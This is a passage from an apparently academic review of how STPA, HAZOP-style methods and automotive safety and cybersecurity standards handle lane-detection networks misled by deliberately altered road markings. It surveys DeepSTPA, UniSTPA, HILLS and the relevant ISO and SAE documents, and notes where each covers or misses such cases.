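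Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a system designed around this idea. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an unmanned aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A separate safety filter checks every command from the network, and a human safety pilot on board can take over. If a command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter looks for the closest safe command by choosing u to minimize

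‖u − u_des‖² subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

where u_des is the network's command, x is the state of the aircraft and each BCᵢ is a safety condition. Each condition starts from a quantity h that must not fall below zero, such as the distance between the two aircraft minus the required minimum. The condition is then

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Suppose α(h) is half of h per second. An aircraft 40 meters outside the minimum distance could then approach at up to 20 meters per second, and one 10 meters outside it at up to 5. At the minimum distance it could not come any closer. A real condition must also allow for how quickly the aircraft can slow down.

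This filter works the same way whatever made the network's command wrong, so its designers do not have to explain the error. But the filter needs x as an input, and in this design it monitors the states of both aircraft independently of the network. The equivalent of x for lane centering would be the car's distance from the true edge of its lane, which the car normally gets from the same network that the altered road has caused to make an error. A filter that used the network's wrong estimate of that distance would let the wrong command through. The reply therefore works for lane centering only if the car has a second source of information about the lane, such as the map that LaneGuard uses.

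The full reply also conflicts with the handbook's rule that the analyst must explain wrong feedback. An analyst can list the unsafe steering commands without looking inside the network, but will struggle to complete the scenarios that lead to them. DeepSTPA and UniSTPA try to supply the missing explanations from the network's development and internal structure.

### Developers in the control structure

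Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) began *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* with a survey. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or its underlying accident model together with machine learning or autonomous systems. They selected 144 papers and kept the 31 that applied STPA to such a system. Autonomous vehicles were the most common subject, and five of the papers covered security as well as safety.

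Most of the 31 papers in the survey analyzed only how a system behaves in use, and just two also covered its development. None looked inside the learned model. Qi and colleagues argue that this omission matters less for ordinary software, because engineers understand how they specified and built it.

DeepSTPA keeps the steps of STPA and enlarges the control structure in two ways. First, it adds the stages of development, which are data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers become controllers whose commands include choices of data and training settings. A bad choice is then a UCA whose effects the analyst can trace to the car on the road.

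Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency braking system built with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error in a simulator to choose actions that earn more reward. Their UCAs include a developer designing an incomplete reward, for example by neglecting a secondary goal, and a developer choosing the wrong training settings. The earlier STPA they compared it with covered only the sensors, controller and brakes, so it could not identify either mistake.

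Kou and colleagues took a similar approach with UniSTPA, which they applied to a Level 3 system for highway driving. They divided the system's life cycle into five stages: information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. They published 14 representative UCAs, 11 of which occur before deployment. In one, the developers prepare driving scenes that leave out tunnel entrances and exits, where the light changes sharply. Kou and colleagues link this to the hazard of the car failing to keep its correct position in the lane. In another, the software that checks planned paths fails to detect conflicts with other vehicles in dense traffic.

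An analyst using plain STPA could already draw the developers above the network. Leveson and Thomas count development processes, company culture and government regulation among the controls that keep a system safe, and their handbook has a chapter on analyzing organizations. Kou and colleagues describe plain STPA as a method for the later phases of development, but the handbook recommends starting before engineers have made the main design decisions. The survey's first gap is therefore mostly in how people have used STPA. A ready-made diagram that includes the developers could still help, since only two of 31 papers covered development without one.

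How a network is developed can affect how it responds to an altered road. Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that the Tesla's network had been trained on broken lines, which may have made it more likely to accept false ones. An analysis limited to the finished car has no obvious way to include that cause. If the control structure includes data preparation, an analyst can ask whether the training images contain enough markings that look like lane lines but are not. The answer would help the developers choose better data, but they still would not know which markings the network would misread after training.

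### Inside the network

DeepSTPA's second direction goes down through the layers of the network. In the braking example, plain STPA already finds that the learned component might not give the correct signal. DeepSTPA adds possible causes within the network. A convolutional layer, which slides a small window across its input to pick out features, may extract too little information if the window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. At the output, the network estimates the future reward of each action and selects the action with the highest estimate, so it may select the wrong action if the estimates are wrong.

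Qi and colleagues give four possible causes for those wrong estimates. The network may generalize poorly to new situations, or training may have struck the wrong balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones. Training may also have had too few examples or provided rewards too rarely. They match these causes with common training techniques, such as adding more varied data. They note that a fuller list would require experts in reinforcement learning, so DeepSTPA still depends on what the participants know.

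Under the handbook's definitions, an oversized window would count as a causal factor behind the wrong braking signal, not as a UCA, because it is a fixed property of the design and not a command. The distinction matters because Leveson and Thomas claim completeness only for their four categories of unsafe command, and an analyst who files causes under the same categories could easily assume that the list of causes is also complete.

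The comparison between the two methods is also weak. Qi and colleagues rate plain STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but they also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and difficult. They do not count the hazards each method found or report testing a braking network for the problems they listed. They reason that a diagram with more control actions will yield more UCAs. This is probably true, but the reasoning favors any method that adds boxes to the diagram.

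A search through the layers might find little when the road has been altered. The network in the 2021 openpilot study kept the car in its lane on unaltered roads, so it may not have had any setting an engineer would call wrong. The attack exploited how the whole network had learned to respond to images.

UniSTPA divides the network by function, which makes it better suited to end-to-end driving, where engineers train one system to get from sensor data to driving decisions. Kou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of end-to-end system. A monolithic system is a single model with no separate stages, so it may not output lane lines. A modular system has separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, with defined interfaces between them, but engineers train the parts together.

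UniSTPA covers only modular systems. Its control structure contains a perception module, a navigation module and a module that predicts what other vehicles will do and plans a path. An analyst can therefore look for problems between modules, such as information arriving so late that the predictions are out of date. A monolithic system would have no interfaces between modules to examine, and openpilot 0.8.13 presents some of the same difficulty.

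An analyst can still write UCAs when the network outputs no separate lane estimate, because the context of a UCA refers to the true lane. STPA's fourth step becomes harder, because the analyst can no longer explain an unsafe command by pointing to an incorrect stored lane position.

None of UniSTPA's 14 published UCAs is a steering command close to the lane edge. Kou and colleagues link four of the 14 to the hazard of a wrong lane position: missing tunnel scenes, unresolved conflicts between sensors at high speed, poor detection of small obstacles, and training that favors fast cruising over safe merging. The only driving command in the deployment stage is an emergency maneuver that the car carries out too late. Kou and colleagues left out other UCAs for lack of space, so a full analysis could well include steering out of the lane. Still, their examples cover the network's development much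 more than the loop in which a misled car drifts toward the line.

The conflict between sensors is closest to the case of an altered road, where the camera might disagree with a detailed map about the lane's position. Kou and colleagues list an improper preference for a single source when sensors disagree as one cause, and their remedy is to keep reassessing each sensor's reliability. They also designed monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path, with responses ranging from asking the driver to take over to switching the system off. They report no tests of these monitors. The monitors receive information from the modules they check, so a lane estimate that was wrong but looked normal might not trigger them.

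### Guidewords for a misread lane line

Molloy and McDermid chose an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which follows what flows through a system and applies a fixed list of guidewords to it. Chemical engineers developed it for pipes, where "more" might mean too much pressure. Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for a whole vehicle but think a method based on flows suits perception better, because perception processes information. The part of the car that makes decisions has to treat perception's picture of the world as true, because it has nothing else to check it against.

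They adapted the guidewords to errors that real systems have made. "More" covers a detector for runway and taxiway lines that also marked the joints in the concrete. "Other than" covers a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", which fits the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and discarded the record of her movement each time.

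With ten guidewords, they analyzed six quantities used in camera-based lane centering, including lane markings, the car's position in the lane and the curvature of the road. Some of the entries closely resemble what researchers have seen in experiments:

| Quantity and guideword | What goes wrong | Possible consequence | Similar experimental result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings, "more" | The system recognizes more lane markings than there are | The car drives across oncoming lanes | The Tesla that steered into an oncoming lane in 2019 |
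| Lane markings, "other than" | The system takes other markings for lane markings | The car follows a path outside its lane | The lane detection models misled by a drawn white line |
| Current curvature, "more" | The system reports a sharper bend than there is | The car steers too far | The bent lane estimate in the 2021 openpilot study |

An analyst could write these entries without knowing about any attack. They also describe the error more specifically than many STPA results do. For instance, Zimmermann's STPA of openpilot had no scenario in which the network delivers a wrong path on time, but the guideword "other than" leads almost directly to one.

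The causes are much less specific. The lane-centering tables list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause of all 26 deviations. The other causes are similarly general, such as a malfunctioning camera, values out of range, or surroundings that obscure the markings. A cause that fits every deviation gives an engineer little help in preventing any one of them. The guidewords thus help the analyst expand "the lane estimate is wrong" into a list of ways it can be wrong, but not identify the images that would make it wrong.

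The guidewords also don't cover errors that cause harm by keeping the same direction over many images, which is how the altered surface moved openpilot out of its lane. "Intermittent" covers errors that come and go, and "early" and "late" concern when the system identifies something. However, STPA's fourth category does prompt an analyst to consider a steering command that lasts too long.

Molloy and McDermid analyzed one type of sensor at a time and left failures that affect several functions at once for later work. The silent lane departure warning in the Camry trials was part of such a failure. An analyst is more likely to find this kind of failure by tracing feedback than by applying guidewords to each quantity separately.

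Molloy and McDermid also consider the objection that a competent designer would find these problems anyway. They answer that similar malfunctions have reached cars on the road. This is a fair reason to write down obvious errors, but it does not show that engineers using the guidewords would have prevented those malfunctions. Molloy and McDermid planned to gather evidence by trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building.

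### Attackers in the published analyses

None of the causes in Molloy and McDermid's lane-centering tables involves an attacker. HILLS, another HAZOP-style method from the same year, covers attacks that alter data. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, and it has three authors in common with DeepSTPA. HILLS applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the development of its learned model, and the model's internal structure. One new guideword, "perturbed", means that an external attacker has altered the data.

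The HILLS case study covers an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. Its tables include data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data, and backdoors, which make a network misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. They also include adversarial inputs to the finished model, described as a "calculated disturbance" in its data. The mitigation given for these inputs is defensive distillation, which trains a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its input.

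The four methods differ in how far they take such inputs:

| Method | Main published example | Adversarial inputs named? | Analyzed? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSTPA | Emergency braking | Only through the word "perturbed" | No | No |
| UniSTPA | Highway driving | No | No | No |
| Molloy and McDermid's HAZOP | Lane centering and cruise control | No | No | No |
| HILLS | Underwater vehicle | Yes | Briefly, with a cause and a mitigation | No |

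DeepSTPA has "perturbed" as one of four subcategories of commands that are unsafe when given. But none of the UCAs, causes or requirements published for the braking system uses this label, so an analyst who adopted DeepSTPA would have no worked example of how to apply it to adversarial inputs.

HILLS goes further but does not specify how the disturbance gets into the input. Its account of the underwater vehicle includes attacks on data transmission, data preparation and path planning, but does not mention changes to the scene in front of the camera. The security versions of STPA have the same omission.

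Naming a mitigation also does not show how well it works. Qi and colleagues suggest connecting threats, causes and mitigations in a Bayesian network. For some threats, they propose setting the probability of occurrence to 100%, so analysts need not guess how often attackers strike. Analysts must still estimate how likely the mitigation is to succeed, and the probabilities in the example are only illustrative. For an adversarial input, that estimate would also depend on what the attacker knows, as the tests of Xu and colleagues' lane line detector showed.

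HILLS does not always require an analysis of the network's inner layers. Qi and colleagues assume that solutions are easier at the higher levels, so analysts can stop once they have found and mitigated every hazard there. For the underwater vehicle, the system-level measures include adding acoustic guidance as a second means of perception and keeping a safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. Acoustic guidance could help even if the network misread an image with high confidence, but keeping a safe distance would help only if the vehicle detected that something was wrong.

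## Safety and security standards: where an altered road falls

A carmaker is more likely to analyze the effects of an altered road if a standard or regulation calls for it. Five documents could apply when an altered road causes a lane detection model to make an error: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on safety of the intended functionality, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI components. The UN regulation is legally binding in the countries that apply it, while the others are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

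Which document applies depends on what caused the wrong lane estimate:

| Cause of the wrong lane estimate | Document that most clearly covers it |
|---|---|
| The camera develops an electrical fault | ISO 26262 |
| The lane line has worn away | ISO 21448 |
| The driver uses lane centering on a type of road it was not designed for | ISO 21448, as misuse |
| A hacker replaces the camera images inside the car | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
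| Someone alters the road surface to mislead the network | None clearly |

### Malfunction, insufficiency or threat

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the car deviate from it. openpilot had no such fault when the altered road surface caused it to steer out of its lane. Becker and colleagues likewise excluded perception failures from their functional safety study of lane centering.

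ISO 21448 fits the event better. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits in its technical capability. A triggering condition is a specific feature of a driving scenario that activates an insufficiency and contributes to hazardous behavior. In the standard's example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. An altered road surface would also meet this definition, because it activates a weakness in how the network identifies lane lines. The definition does not depend on how the condition arose or whether anyone intended it.

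ISO 21448 distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and calls for manufacturers to evaluate the remaining risk from both. An altered road has been a known scenario since the Tesla and openpilot experiments, so a manufacturer who accepts that the standard applies would have little excuse for leaving it out of the evaluation.

But ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and its definition of misuse leaves out deliberate changes to the system and any use of the system to cause harm. Someone who alters a road is neither using the car nor changing its systems, so the relevant exclusion is the one for cybersecurity threats.

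A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, but keeps the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, within ISO 21448. An altered road could fall under either standard, because a road surface is passive infrastructure and a network that misreads it arguably has a security vulnerability. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so a new edition could settle the question.

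ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, starts from assets, which are things worth protecting. As *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains, a cybersecurity property is a quality of an asset that needs protection, such as its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat scenario is a potential cause of a damaging breach of such a property. The standard requires engineers to analyze the attack paths that could lead to each threat scenario.

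Whether an altered road is a threat scenario depends on which assets the engineers list, so two teams could follow the standard carefully and reach different answers. A team that lists the lane estimate would find a loss of integrity, because the altered road has made the estimate wrong. If the team lists only the camera data, it would find no such loss, because the camera recorded the road accurately.

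UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each vehicle type before authorities approve it. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Lane detection software runs on such components, but the attacker alters only the road, so the regulation does not make it obvious that an altered road is among the threats a manufacturer must assess.

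A planned supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 would help engineers decide how much effort to devote to a threat once it has been listed. *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), a presentation by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes the draft. Engineers would set an assurance level for each cybersecurity goal based on the severity of the impact and the attack vector, then pass that level down to the components responsible. The draft also includes a target for how feasible an attack may be, which HORIBA MIRA expected to appear in an informative annex.

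### Overlaps and gaps between the standards

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) argue that neither safety nor security analysis fully covers the weaknesses of neural networks. They combine the risk assessments in ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 and apply both to the same perception system. Adversarial inputs appear in both halves of the assessment. The safety half lists a crash or missed detection caused by a crafted input, with the goal of making the network robust to manipulation of its sensor inputs or the environment. The security half lists an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the feasibility of that attack as moderate, because it requires physical access, and the overall risk as high.

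This is close to an altered road, but the entries show how easily the categories can be confused. Pavlitska and colleagues classify the crafted object as a breach of sensor data integrity, and another physical attack, a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road, as a breach of the integrity of the network's output. An altered road fits the second category better. They also use ISO 26262's assessment for errors that fall within the scope of ISO 21448, and they assume a car at Level 3 or above. For adversarial inputs, they assume that no driver can take over, which isn't true of ordinary lane centering.

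In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) identify a gap between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how easily the driver can control it. Ratings range from "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary quality processes are enough, to ASIL D, the strictest integrity level. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers often assume a component rated QM needs no SOTIF analysis.

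Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the function may switch on when the driver still needs to steer. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF assessment, however, they found that it could cause severe injuries and that drivers could not always control it, so ISO 21448 required them to evaluate the risk further. Developers of a lane detection model for a Level 2 car might likewise rate it QM because a driver is supervising, then skip the SOTIF analysis, which is the one most likely to include a misread road.

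The ISO 26262 rating is also awkward to apply to an altered road, because it depends on what counts as the driving situation. For a hazard with the highest severity and the least controllability, the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce gives ASIL A, the lowest integrity level, in the rarest situations and ASIL D, the highest, in the most common ones. An engineer who counted the altered surface as part of the situation would choose the rarest class and get ASIL A. One who counted it as the cause of the error, and highway driving as the situation, would choose the most common class and get ASIL D.

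ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to the network itself. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and covers undesired vehicle behavior that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in those components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the complete vehicle function under ISO 26262, and adds ISO 21448 for systems with complex sensors. Lane centering would need all three, not counting any security standards.

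According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses a network's lack of robustness, which in their usage includes vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. But the document's scope excludes hazard analysis and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to the vehicle-level standards. If the SOTIF team treats an altered road as a security matter and the security team treats it as a perception problem, the engineers who develop the network may never receive a requirement that covers it.

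*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards provide no way to turn the acceptable risk for a whole Level 3 vehicle into measurable targets for its AI component, such as error rates. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already set these targets. Setting them for an altered road would be harder still, because an error rate measured on ordinary roads is a poor guide to how a network responds to a surface designed to mislead it.

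ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and is already replacing it with a series. The first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, will define the series' vocabulary and reached an early stage of development in October 2026.

Pavlitska and colleagues identify one standard, ANSI/UL 4600, that explicitly mentions adversarial vulnerabilities. It also requires rigorous justification for safety claims. However, it concerns autonomous vehicles, while most cars with lane centering rely on a driver.

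As these documents are worded, the network's weakness, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it, fits better under ISO 21448, and the attacker fits better under ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer that gave the event to only one team could therefore miss either the weakness or the attacker, although with STPA-Sec both teams would at least start from the same UCA.

### Using STPA to find triggering conditions

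ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to identify potential triggering conditions systematically, and it gives STPA as one of several possible methods. Its worked STPA example is in an informative annex, which contains guidance rather than requirements. The STPA example in ISO/PAS 8800 is also informative. A manufacturer can therefore conform to either document without using STPA.

In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023), Graubohm, Loba and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig tested how well the suggestion works. They analyzed a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself under certain conditions without a driver as backup. They chose one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviors that could cause it. The vehicle could fail to stop for a person in its lane, or it could leave its lane toward a person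 nearby. A car misled by an altered road might also do the second.

The researchers derived 14 UCAs from these two behaviors and set aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They removed the scenarios that belonged to functional safety, such as faults in control units or communication networks, which left 55. They then added their own step, linking each scenario to triggering conditions and recording the functional insufficiency that connected the two. For instance, a vehicle might react too late to a person because perception supplied wrong information. The triggering condition could be low sun, and the insufficiency would be the sensors' poor handling of glare.

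The analysis produced 18 triggering conditions. Some were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. The named examples, including rain, a wet road and a dirty road, involve no attacker.

Graubohm and colleagues concluded that STPA is suitable for identifying triggering conditions but needs more precise instructions. They found its fourth step too vague to produce a list of these conditions reliably. The example in ISO 21448 is even vaguer, because it goes straight from unsafe control actions to causal factors without describing loss scenarios. They think this omission could limit an analysis to insufficiencies that engineers already know about.

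The researchers' second criticism is that STPA needs a list of hazards as its input but does little to help find them, although several publications present it as a method for identifying hazards. If they had left lane departure off their own list of hazardous behaviors, they would have missed every UCA that causes it, along with the triggering conditions behind those UCAs.

They also questioned STPA's distinction between a flawed control algorithm and a flawed process model. For the control units in their vehicle, they could not tell the possible causes of the two apart. The distinction would probably be even less useful for a network that outputs a trajectory directly.

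Other researchers had complained that STPA turns into haphazard brainstorming, much as Oscarsson and colleagues found in their workshops. Graubohm and colleagues replied that the search is targeted, because each cause has to explain a specific unsafe command. Both observations can be true, since the method led Graubohm and colleagues to the possibility that perception supplied wrong information, but they needed to know about cameras to think of low sun. They left open how to check that such an analysis was thorough enough and whether it would scale beyond one hazard.

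Yang, Di and colleagues, at the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex, are more optimistic about completeness. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, they apply STPA to a Level 3 highway system. They include the road environment in the controlled process and treat driving scenarios as results of its interaction with the car, rather than as a separate list that engineers must compile. They argue that completeness is then no longer theoretically impossible. But it would be relative to their model of the environment, which they simplified to keep the analysis manageable and planned to describe in a later paper. If the model cannot represent a misleading road surface, none of the scenarios it produces will include one.

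### Carmakers, suppliers and the missing context

A carmaker often buys its perception system from another company, which makes STPA harder to apply. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry with an average of 15 years' experience. Two of the three researchers work at Volvo Cars. All three note that ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, recommend STPA without explaining how to divide the work between companies.

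Twelve of the 14 experts confirmed that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details. Twelve also said that a supplier does not receive the definition of the complete vehicle function, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. A company that supplies only lane detection may be unable to carry out the first steps of STPA, because it cannot judge when a steering command is unsafe without knowing how the car uses the lane estimate.

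The terminology adds to the difficulty. Nouri and colleagues found that some guidelines match UCAs to the hazards in ISO 21448, while other work matches them to a later design stage. Graubohm and colleagues objected to the first approach because a UCA is a command from a controller, whereas hazardous behavior is a movement of the whole vehicle. In the openpilot experiments, the UCA was the leftward steering command and the hazardous behavior was the car leaving its lane.

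Nouri and colleagues propose a version of STPA called Sub-STPA, in which the carmaker analyzes the whole vehicle and passes the resulting safety requirements to the supplier. The supplier uses these requirements in place of the losses and hazards of the first step, and its control structure contains only its own subsystem. For one vision system, this reduced the control structure diagram from eight elements to two. The researchers presented both versions to 14 experts without saying which was their own, and 11 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier. This shows that the idea appeals to practitioners, but nobody in the study used it to analyze a real system.

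Sub-STPA would both help and hinder an analysis of altered roads. In the researchers' example, the input to the vision system is light from the environment, so the supplier's diagram starts with the scene in front of the camera. Security methods that follow devices and data links don't start there. But a supplier who sees only its own subsystem could not tell that the lane departure warning and the steering both rely on its lane estimate, as they did in the Camry trials. The carmaker would have to find that shared dependence and write a requirement about it.

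### What SAE J3307 fixes

Until 2025, engineers could use a handbook and recommended practices to show that they had done STPA properly, but there was no standard. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, sets out the terminology, the steps, the order of activities and the expected results. Vernacchia (2025), who chairs the SAE task force that wrote the standard, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that each part of the four steps has objectives, general activities and work products that the team must document.

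The standard specifies what an STPA must include, while a companion document, SAE International's J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), recommends how to do it. J3187 has an appendix on SOTIF. Nouri and colleagues point out that J3187 favors older methods, such as fault trees, for detailed analysis of subsystems. An engineer who followed that advice might stop using STPA when the analysis reaches the lane detection model.

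J3307 partly addresses the complaint that nobody can check how thorough an STPA was. A reviewer can now ask for each required work product and see whether the team skipped a step. A complete set of documents could still omit the altered road, because a team can list loss scenarios as required without thinking of that cause.

SAE also does not require anyone to use the standard. A company can adopt it voluntarily, or a customer can demand it in a contract. The standard may support security engineering as well as safety, but the guidance on security is less developed. Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (September 2025) reported that the task force was still writing the J3187 appendix on STPA and security engineering.
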